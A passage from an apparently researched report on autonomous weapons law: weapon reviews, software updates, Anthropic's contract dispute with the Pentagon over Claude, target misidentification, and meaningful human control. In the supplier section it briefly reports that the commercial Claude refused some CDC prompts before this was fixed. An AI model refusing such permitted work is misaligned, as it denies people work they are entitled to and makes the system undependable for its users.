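States already have a duty to review new weapons, which could catch some of these changes before anyone is hurt. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, usually through defence ministry lawyers advised by engineers and doctors, and rarely publishes the result. The reviewers check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately, and whether the army could lawfully use it as planned.

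A review covers only a weapon's expected use. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol accepts that a state need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. This is reasonable, since reviewers could otherwise approve almost nothing. But approval for one use is little evidence that another is lawful. For example, a lawyer's approval of an anti-ship munition for the open sea does not cover its use in a harbour.

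A 2006 ICRC guide therefore says that states should also review existing weapons after modifications that alter their function. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS similarly said that states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The draft used "should" for these measures, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, asked for changes that would make them requirements in a binding treaty. By September the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", according to Turkey's statement, which tied the reviews to each state's own obligations. The stronger verb may therefore change little for states outside the protocol.

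The reference to anticipated effects is useful because a weapon's surroundings can affect its danger as much as its software does. In 2005 the US Army began using a land version of the Phalanx gun in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. The gun's missed shots fall into the water at sea, but they would fall on people when fired over a base beside a town, so the Army used ammunition that destroys itself in the air. A reviewer who looked only at how the gun selected its targets could have missed the main danger, which was falling ammunition.

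Article 36 would probably apply to the border tower only at a late stage. A police force that buys a camera is not acquiring a means of warfare, and the article doesn't cover police weapons that aren't used in war. If the army took over the border at the start of a war, it would arguably adopt the tower as a means of warfare and would have to review it then, even if the tower had not been modified. UN guidance from 2020 recommends legal reviews of less-lethal weapons for police, but it isn't binding.

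If a state applied the December draft's threshold to the tower, a new lens would not normally require a review. The launcher, automatic firing and the gun clearly would. A new version of the classifier that the maker describes as a routine improvement is the difficult case.

Retraining a neural network, the kind of software most image classifiers use, adjusts a very large number of values together, so engineers often can't say which functions it will affect, as they usually can with a new mechanical part. A company might add night-time images so that the tower stops mistaking deer for people after dark, and unintentionally change how it scores children in daylight. This can happen without any change to the surrounding program. Testers have to compare the old and new versions on the same images to find the difference, and they can miss situations they didn't think to include.

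A series of small updates might also each fall below the threshold for a "significant impact" but together produce a system that behaves quite differently from the one the lawyers approved. A state could avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of the version just before it. Systems that learn while in use raise the same problem without any update. The December draft addressed this by asking states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

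Armies have good reasons not to send every software patch for legal review, because some fixes are urgent. In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud because a timing error had built up over about a hundred hours of continuous operation. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Drone units in Ukraine have even less time to wait for updates because their opponents keep changing their jamming.

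US Directive 3000.09 is meant to separate the two kinds of change. After a software change, engineers must retest the system to check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must review it again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. This seems about right in principle, and other states could adopt it within their own Article 36 procedures. But whether it works depends on who decides that a difference is substantial, and the programme office that wants the update is a poor choice.

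Networks are harder to review than updates. An army with 20 sensors, 5 command systems and 10 weapons can form 1,000 different chains with one of each, and nobody will review them all. Sari points out that the GGE's text, read broadly, might require a review of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, because it may feed data to an autonomous weapon. A more workable procedure would be to review each weapon together with conditions for the data it accepts, such as how accurate and how recent a position must be. Any sensor that met those conditions could then connect, and a new kind of data would require a new review. This would not catch every fault that arises only when particular machines work together, so armies would still need to test the combinations they use most.

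A buyer faces a further obstacle when a foreign company supplies the updates. Turkey stated for the record that the GGE's report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these secret, but a government that can't see any of them has to rely on its own tests and the company's word. A small country may not have the staff to test each version before soldiers install it.

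### A supplier's limits on use

A supplier can also try to prevent repurposing by contract. This is important for language models, which can do so many tasks that a customer can repurpose one by asking it a different question. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

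The department accepted those limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

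Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but the department had not accepted. His objection to surveillance was broader. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life, on a massive scale.

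Hegseth argued that the military, within the law, decides how to use its tools. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because a commander whose drones have lost their radio link may well see a ban on an area of use as a veto on an operation. But a department that finds a supplier's terms unacceptable can buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help it switch.

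Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

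Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes, and the courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand and had not met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models, but later largely abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Lin also noted that the department could still choose another vendor.

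On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the military might not be able to depend on Claude because of the model's built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the statute covers.

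The majority's worry has some basis, since a model's training can make it refuse tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the military used a separate version. Henderson's reading looks better suited to a law about sabotage. Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that states its limits in the contract gives the customer a chance to plan around them.

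The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Lin's ruling against the government under one statute was still in effect when the appeals court ruled for the government under the other in September.

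Anthropic's limits were weaker than the fight over them suggests, whatever the courts decide. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The military version had a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score, but the company had no access to the scores and the tool could not stop anything. If an officer had used Claude to select targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might not have known until the press reported it.

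Other suppliers have had varying control over how customers use their products. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it didn't want anyone to use its drones in combat, but soldiers kept getting them through resellers. SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network itself, so it can restrict customers after the sale. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. That kind of limit works much better than a contract clause, but it gives a private company power over a battle, which few governments will accept from a supplier they depend on.

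Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would remove even the contractual limits for every AI company that wants the department's business. The military could then connect a general-purpose model to a weapon whenever the law allows it. The most specific U.S. rules on this are in Directive 3000.09, the department's own policy.

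## How targets are misidentified

Any rule about what an autonomous weapon may attack depends on how well the weapon recognises permitted targets. A drone restricted to tanks may still hit a tractor, or a tank whose crew is surrendering. These mistakes have different causes, and better cameras would prevent only some of them.

### Three kinds of error

In the simplest case, the sensor or its software misreads the object. A tractor with a hot engine, seen from an angle that hides its cab, can match the profile of an armoured vehicle. Engineers can measure this kind of error fairly easily by showing the software thousands of labelled pictures and counting its mistakes.

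Software can also identify a target correctly but get its legal status wrong. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded still looks like a soldier, but the law protects him. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the GGE that software cannot accurately separate combatants from civilians, because there is no stable and universal "combatant" profile for it to match. This claim is probably too strong, since software can learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag. It is harder to judge whether a man carrying a crate towards a trench is taking a direct part in the fighting, because that depends on what is in the crate and why he is carrying it, and a picture may show neither.

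Finally, a correct identification can go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but is carrying only civilians again by the time of the strike. This is one of its reasons for wanting to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

The strike on the girls' school in Minab, which a preliminary inquiry blamed on outdated data, seems to have been an error of this kind. US military staff had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to *CNN* (Σγούρδου, 2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, so AI's role remained unresolved. If these reports are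 right, more accurate image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to check the old entry against recent pictures of the site.

### Misses, false alarms and unfamiliar conditions

A false positive is an alert about something that is not a target, and a false negative is a target that the software misses. Designers can reduce one kind of error by moving the alert threshold, but this increases the other. No threshold eliminates both, because the software will always rate some tractors as more likely to be tanks than some real tanks.

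The number of remaining errors depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the software's training images. A neural network learns whatever distinguishes one class from another in those images. That may be the outline of a gun barrel, but it may also be the mud the tanks were photographed in, which doesn't help identify a tank on a road.

Ordinary testing can hide this weakness. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that data scientists commonly split one dataset at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. The test pictures then come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training pictures, so a good result is little evidence that the software will work in a different winter in a different country. The GGE's draft going into its final session required testing in realistic and variable environments, which the ICRC called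 essential.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the Dutch research institute TNO, measured how much accuracy a military detector can lose when vehicles are camouflaged. They further trained a general-purpose object detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on seven of those types with and without camouflage. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines how correctly it names vehicles and how accurately it marks their positions, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80 percent of answers were right.

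| Test pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 |
| All camouflaged vehicles | 56.8 |
| Foliage | 54.1 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Multi-spectral covers, meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor | 75.4 |

Foliage and nets impaired the detector most because they break up a vehicle's outline. The vehicles were mostly close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The seven vehicle types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, so a drone that confuses the two may attack its own side.

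The researchers then used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage onto training pictures. When these pictures made up a quarter of the training material, the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and it did no worse on uncamouflaged ones. Even crude black bars drawn across the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, presumably because the detector learned to recognize a vehicle when only part of it was visible.

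These results come from one detector and 303 camouflaged pictures, and an army with a large archive could probably train on more than 24 pictures per vehicle. The size of the drop matters more than the exact scores. The repair worked because the researchers knew what change to prepare for, but in a war the enemy chooses the change and can choose another when the first stops working.

Some camouflage uses patterns designed to make detection software fail. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested patterns matched to a kind of scene. They still misled the detector when the same vehicles were pasted into five new backgrounds of that kind. However, *VFACamou* (2026) found that existing methods become less effective as a drone changes its height and angle, and that people easily notice many of the patterns. Having the drone circle a vehicle,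 or having a person watch the video, therefore gives some protection against this camouflage.

Decoys trick an attacker into mistaking a fake for a real target. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and the Washington Post reported that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Russian officers chose those targets, so decoys can fool people as well as machines. But a machine with a fixed target profile may be easier to fool repeatedly, because once an enemy finds a decoy that matches the profile, it should work on every copy of the weapon.

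A weapon could also check whether its surroundings look unfamiliar and hold its fire if they do. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies such monitoring for systems like drones, which have limited computing power and little time. It notes that even models built for aerial and satellite images perform inconsistently when conditions change. Monitoring seems well worth requiring, but it would mainly catch misidentified objects, and a soldier surrendering in a familiar field would not trigger it.

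### When genuine targets are rare

Even software that performs as well in the field as in testing can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an army scans 100,000 people in a city, 100 of whom are fighters it may lawfully attack. The software detects 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 fighters and 999 other people, so only about 9 percent of its 1,094 alerts are right.

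A maker could truthfully advertise this software as 99 percent accurate, because it classifies about 99,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would score 99.9 percent. It is more useful for a commander to know what share of the alerts are right, which depends on how rare the targets are. Lavender's reported 90 percent was a share of this kind, because it described the names already on the list.

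How much human review helps depends on how many false alerts the reviewers catch. The table assumes that they never reject a genuine alert.

| Human review | Correct alerts left | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Removes 20% of false alerts | 95 | 799 | 11% |
| Removes 80% of false alerts | 95 | 200 | 32% |

Even the better reviewers leave about two civilians on the list for every fighter. This favorable estimate assumes that they reject no genuine alerts, but people who reject more alerts usually reject some genuine ones too. If they rejected a tenth of the genuine alerts, about 86 fighters would remain.

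For 95 percent of the alerts to be right without any review, the software could wrongly flag only five of the 99,900 civilians, or about one in 20,000. Alternatively, the army could use the same software in a desert with 200 vehicles, half of them enemy tanks. It would flag 95 tanks and one other vehicle, so about 99 percent of its alerts would be right. Limits on where a weapon operates can therefore improve the accuracy of its alerts more than years of engineering. For the same reason, an army probably should not apply a test result from the desert to the city, even if the cameras work equally well in both.

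### Why an alert and a shot need different thresholds

A border force might be satisfied with software whose alerts are right about 9 percent of the time. If a guard needs a minute to look at each alert, checking 1,094 alerts takes about 18 hours and finds 95 of the 100 people the force was looking for. A weapon that fired at every one of those alerts would attack 999 people by mistake.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two thresholds are. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, *H* the harm of acting on a false one and *M* the harm of ignoring a genuine one. Acting does less expected harm than ignoring the alert when

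*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If a false alert wastes one minute and the force considers a missed intruder as bad as 99 wasted minutes, a guard should look at the screen whenever *p* is above 1 percent. If an army considers wrongly killing a civilian 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, it should hold fire unless *p* is above 95 percent. These weights are invented, and IHL contains no such formula, only the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. But anyone who takes a civilian's life seriously would set a far higher threshold for using force than for looking at a screen.

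This makes arming the border tower riskier than it looks. The tower's makers would have set a low threshold for alerts, because checking a false alarm caused by a deer takes a guard only a moment. If an engineer later connects a launcher to the same alerts, the low threshold applies to the launcher too. Raising it would reduce false alarms, but the tower would miss more people, and a border force used to catching nearly everyone might resist the change.

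A threshold on the software's score is also different from a threshold on *p*, because the score measures resemblance to a profile. A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95 percent chance of being right only if somebody has checked scores against outcomes in similar surroundings, with genuine targets about as common.

### How errors pass between systems

Armies often try to reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. This works very well if the sensors err independently. In the city example, if a second sensor had the same error rates, both sensors would flag about 90 of the fighters but only about 10 of the 99,900 civilians, so 90 percent of the people flagged by both would be fighters.

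However, sensors are rarely independent. Two cameras trained on the same pictures may misidentify the same people, and in the worst case the second camera removes none of the 999 false alerts. The mistake then looks more certain to the officer because the two systems agree. Information is also lost when one program passes its result to another. A program may rate a lorry as 60 percent likely to be military but send only the word "military" to a shared map, and the next program then treats that as fact.

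The downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows how one wrong reading can distort later judgements. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down the airliner shortly after it left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people on board. A human operator fired the missiles from a mobile launcher with its own radar.

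The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the error to a misaligned launcher. The crew had not realigned the system with north after the unit moved, so everything on the screen appeared 107 degrees away from its true direction. The airliner was to the south-east, where the airport is, but the operator saw an object coming from roughly the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

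About 25 seconds after detecting the object, the operator tried to report it to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He classified the object as a threat and fired 20 seconds later, without the permission that the rules required. He fired again after another 30 seconds. By the Iranian account, the same centre had cleared the flight to start its engines about 20 minutes earlier. If so, the operator fired without knowing about the airliner, although others in the air-defence network did.

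The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, but it rejects Iran's emphasis on his mistakes. The misalignment should not have affected the object's apparent speed or whether it appeared to be climbing, and a climbing airliner behaves differently from an incoming cruise missile. Nine other flights had left the airport that night, which gave his commanders a chance to notice that his picture of the airspace did not match theirs. Iran had also kept the airspace open while its missile crews were on the highest alert.

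Canada's investigators had no access to the crew or the launcher's recorders, and Iran's civil investigators left the military's conduct out of their final report. So nobody outside Iran knows exactly what the operator checked. The airliner's transponder was correctly broadcasting its identity, but the launcher may have been unable to read it, because Russian-made equipment of this type can use a different radio band from civilian aircraft.

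An autonomous launcher with the same misalignment would have received the same false direction. It might still have done better if its designers had made it check direction against speed and climb. Software could also have enforced the ban on firing without permission. But a weapon built to keep working under jamming is instructed to carry on, rather than hold fire, when it loses its link.

### Eight hours over Kabul

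The operator near Tehran had less than a minute to decide, but American forces watched a man for about eight hours before a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 and still mistook him for a terrorist. Three days earlier, a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing that commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks in the 36 hours before the strike, and that several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

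A white Corolla stopped that morning at a compound that the Americans linked to a local branch of Islamic State. They had as many as six drones over the compound and followed the car all day. They saw men load it with containers that they took for explosives. At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired a missile at the parked car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes what the people watching him had misread. The containers held water for his home, where the supply was unreliable. A laptop bag from his boss seemed to match intelligence about how the airport bombers had worked. One of his stops was the aid organisation's office, which the strike team did not recognise.

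The drones' cameras accurately showed a car, several men, a bag and containers. The watchers misinterpreted what they saw, so sharper video would probably not have prevented the error. The Corolla was also poor evidence because it is the most common car in Afghanistan. Thousands of innocent people drive one, which creates the same problem as the 999 false alerts.

Once the team mistakenly suspected Ahmadi, it interpreted new information to fit that suspicion. It took a man who walked up to the car in the courtyard for a "co-conspirator", but he was Ahmadi's cousin and had once worked for the US military as a contractor. After the strike, officers thought a large fireball confirmed that the car had carried explosives, but the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

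Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing what supports a belief and overlooking what contradicts it. CBS News reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody on the team noticed. According to press accounts cited by Just Security, CIA analysts elsewhere saw signs of children but could not warn the team in time.

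McKenzie said that the strike "was not a rushed strike", but at the same briefing he described "extreme time pressure". Said leaned towards the second view. He told reporters that he had spent weeks on data the team had to absorb "in a matter of hours", according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Both descriptions can be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but not to find out who owns it. But the team spent much of that time collecting more of the same kind of evidence. A colleague whose only job was to argue that Ahmadi was innocent might have helped more than another hour of video, and Said recommended something close to this.

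### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

People made the decisive errors in Tehran and Kabul, so supporters of autonomous weapons can reasonably ask whether machines would have done worse. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties during the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003.

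A machine does not get tired or have a life to protect, so it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. The crew of a launcher like the one near Tehran, for example, knows that an attacking air force will try to destroy the launcher first. In Kabul, software that only looked for children might have spotted the one in the video. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 ways in which civilian harm comes about, based on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents, and concludes that AI could at least partly reduce all of them.

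These findings show that people make many mistakes, but not that autonomous weapons make fewer. A finding that misidentification caused half of civilian casualties doesn't give soldiers' error rate, because it omits how many people they looked at and correctly left alone. Much of what AI could do to reduce harm also doesn't require autonomous weapons. For example, a program can warn a pilot about a child without being able to fire. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

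The comparison with frightened soldiers also doesn't always apply. An autonomous drone would often replace a remotely controlled one, whose pilot is in no danger and can also wait. The argument is stronger for a missile defence system, which may replace a crew under fire.

A fair test would give trained people, the software, and people assisted by the software the same scenes, information and time. The scenes would need to include surrender, camouflage, outdated intelligence and realistic numbers of civilians, and people from outside the project should choose them so that the makers could not train the software on them. Because a weapon that hardly ever fired would otherwise look the safest, testers would have to set the software's threshold so that it missed as many genuine targets as the people did.

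Such a test would need to be large. If software made no mistakes in 3,000 independent cases, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. A laboratory cannot reproduce the fear that is supposed to make people perform worse than machines, though exercises with tired crews and simulated attacks would come closer.

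Larry Lewis of CNA called a focus on human control at the final engagement "too narrow" and recommended judging outcomes such as civilian casualties, according to CNA's summary of his report. Researchers could then compare how many civilians were killed in similar attacks with and without autonomous weapons in real operations. They would also have to count attacks that an army carried out only because autonomy had made them easier, since a lower error rate per attack could still mean more civilian deaths if the number of attacks tripled.

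Comparing outcomes also requires someone to find the errors. The most senior American officer called the Kabul strike "righteous" while the military was still examining it, and the military's first account put the number of dead too low. Reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post then reconstructed what had happened. Without that kind of check, military records might have listed Ahmadi as a correctly identified target, and software would have been trained or graded on that error as if it were a correct answer.

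## What meaningful human control requires

People watched Zemari Ahmadi's car for eight hours before a person fired the missile that killed him, so putting humans in charge does not by itself prevent a wrongful attack. Campaigners, the ICRC and many states therefore want more than mere human involvement. They usually call this stronger standard meaningful human control, but governments still disagree about the term and what it would require.

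### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a small British disarmament group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in a briefing paper in April 2013. British ministers had said that weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what that meant. It wanted the government to commit to meaningful human control over each individual attack. Without that commitment, ministers could claim that a weapon was under human control because someone had switched it on earlier in the day.

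Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control. But someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without knowing why, does not control the attack in any useful sense. Governments find this second case harder to exclude, because it satisfies any rule that only requires a human to make the final decision. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender probably lacked meaningful control by this standard.

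Article 36 (2024) later wrote that states must not permit any weapon "or practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. The word "practice" extends the demand beyond autonomous weapons to practices such as approving a computer's target list without reading it.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing, in their influential paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

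Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would not attack a tank while children are standing beside it, the weapon must not attack it either. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

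Suppose a trained officer launches a simple munition that dives on any hot engine in a valley, knowing that it cannot recognise an ambulance. If it hits one, investigators can trace the deaths to somebody who understood the risk. But the munition fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the red cross on the roof. A more advanced drone might meet the tracking condition by reliably breaking off whenever civilians come near, as its users would want. It would still fail the tracing condition if its designers understood only their own components and the unit that launched it had not been trained to use it.

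Neither condition requires a person to watch a screen. On this account, a weapon could attack without anyone approving the shot and still be under meaningful human control, while a pilot who pulls the trigger might not have that control. The account explains the button-presser case well, but the tracking condition is hard to turn into a rule. Testers can check whether a drone breaks off an attack when children are present in daylight, but they cannot list every reason that would make a decent commander hold fire.

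Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wanted human control to stop a malfunction before it causes unlawful harm, ensure that somebody is accountable, and keep moral decisions about force with people. They proposed that negotiators write "if-then" rules that set how much control a weapon needs based on its mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks. The rules might allow a gun that shoots only at missiles over open sea to operate under a supervisor with a veto, but require a person to choose every target in a town.

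### Five practical conditions

These theories and the later proposals suggest five things that a person needs in order to control an attack.

| Condition | What the person needs | How it can be missing with a human formally in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Current facts about the target and the people nearby | The screen shows a score but not the evidence behind it |
| Understanding | A sound idea of how the weapon behaves in these surroundings, including its usual mistakes | The crew trained on an older version of the software |
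| Time | Long enough to use the information before it is too late | Targets arrive faster than anyone can read the files |
| Power to intervene | A working way to refuse, limit or stop the attack | The radio link fails, or superiors punish refusals |
| Responsibility | A duty to answer for the result, known in advance | Several offices each took part, and each can blame another |

Meaningful human control requires all of these conditions. The Kabul team had hours to decide and full power to hold fire, but it did not know who Ahmadi was.

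Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that a key component of meaningful human control is adequately understanding a system's effects in the setting where people use it. That understanding depends on how predictable and explainable the system is. A commander needs to know how an autonomous weapon performs, such as how often it confuses lorries with armoured vehicles in snow, but doesn't need to know how a neural network adjusts its values. Similarly, gunners use firing tables that show where shells land, without needing to know the chemistry of propellant.

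Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is too strong as a claim about law, because a court can convict a commander for recklessly launching a weapon that nobody could control. It is much more convincing as a claim about fairness. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little real power. A rule that named a responsible officer without requiring the other four conditions would put people in that position.

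Autonomy does not always reduce control. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers, pointed out that new techniques can give operators more frequent updates and a chance to intervene sooner. A drone that sends live video until the last seconds before impact may leave its operator with more control than a gunner has over a shell already in the air.

The person may also have to exercise control before the attack. According to a position paper from the ICRC (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, so the commander has to judge a range of possible attacks at once. Human Rights Watch (2025) accepted that control need not be absolute. It had difficulty saying whether indirect control could be enough, because the chair's background paper had not clearly defined "direct" and "indirect".

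### The rival official wordings

The United States has the oldest official standard of the four in the table below. Since 2012, its Directive 3000.09 has required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two outside researchers on the site of West Point's Lieber Institute, explains that "appropriate" deliberately sets no single threshold. A defensive system against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition that circles over a city.

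The table applies each wording to a commander who wants to send ten tank-hunting drones over a valley for six hours. The third column is an interpretation, since no court has applied any of these standards to such a case.

| Wording | Who uses it | What the commander would have to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners, the ICRC, many states | Know what the drones are likely to hit in this valley, keep a way to limit or stop them, and answer for the result | How much of each is enough |
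| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | Judge that the attack is lawful, using drones whose design and procedures allow that judgement | What is appropriate, which the department decides for itself |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | GGE draft of December 2025 | Assess the law, and keep effects predictable by limiting targets, time, area and number of attacks | Whether the limits are duties, since states only "should" ensure them |
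| "Control and human judgment" | GGE report of September 2026 | Judge the expected effects and set limits that keep the attack lawful | How far software and procedures can supply the control |

A careful commander might act the same way under all four wordings. The choice of wording would matter more with a careless commander, because it affects what a critic or a court could say afterwards. Under the American wording, that commander could defend six hours without supervision as appropriate to the mission, and an outsider would have no agreed standard for judging that claim.

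In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, from a campaigning organisation. Many delegations called this too weak to protect civilians. Good faith is an odd standard, since the Kabul team seems to have acted in good faith. Requiring "care" does add something, because people can sincerely believe a target is legitimate after checking it carelessly.

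Some delegations also objected that human control does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the problems of this century, not whether its words are already in the law. States that oppose a new treaty do not always reject the term. In September, Russia's delegate opposed new restrictions but still called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript.

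In its final session, the group changed the draft's wording from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript of that debate records the reasons. Israel feared that readers would take the older phrase to require continuous human supervision of the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. For example, a software limit that keeps a drone inside a set area controls the drone even when no person is acting. In the British view, humans must still make the judgements that apply the law.

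Portugal insisted that control must be human too. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph also said that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that the phrase "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement merely remote or procedural. This worry seems fair, because nearly every weapon is under indirect human control in the sense that somebody designed it.

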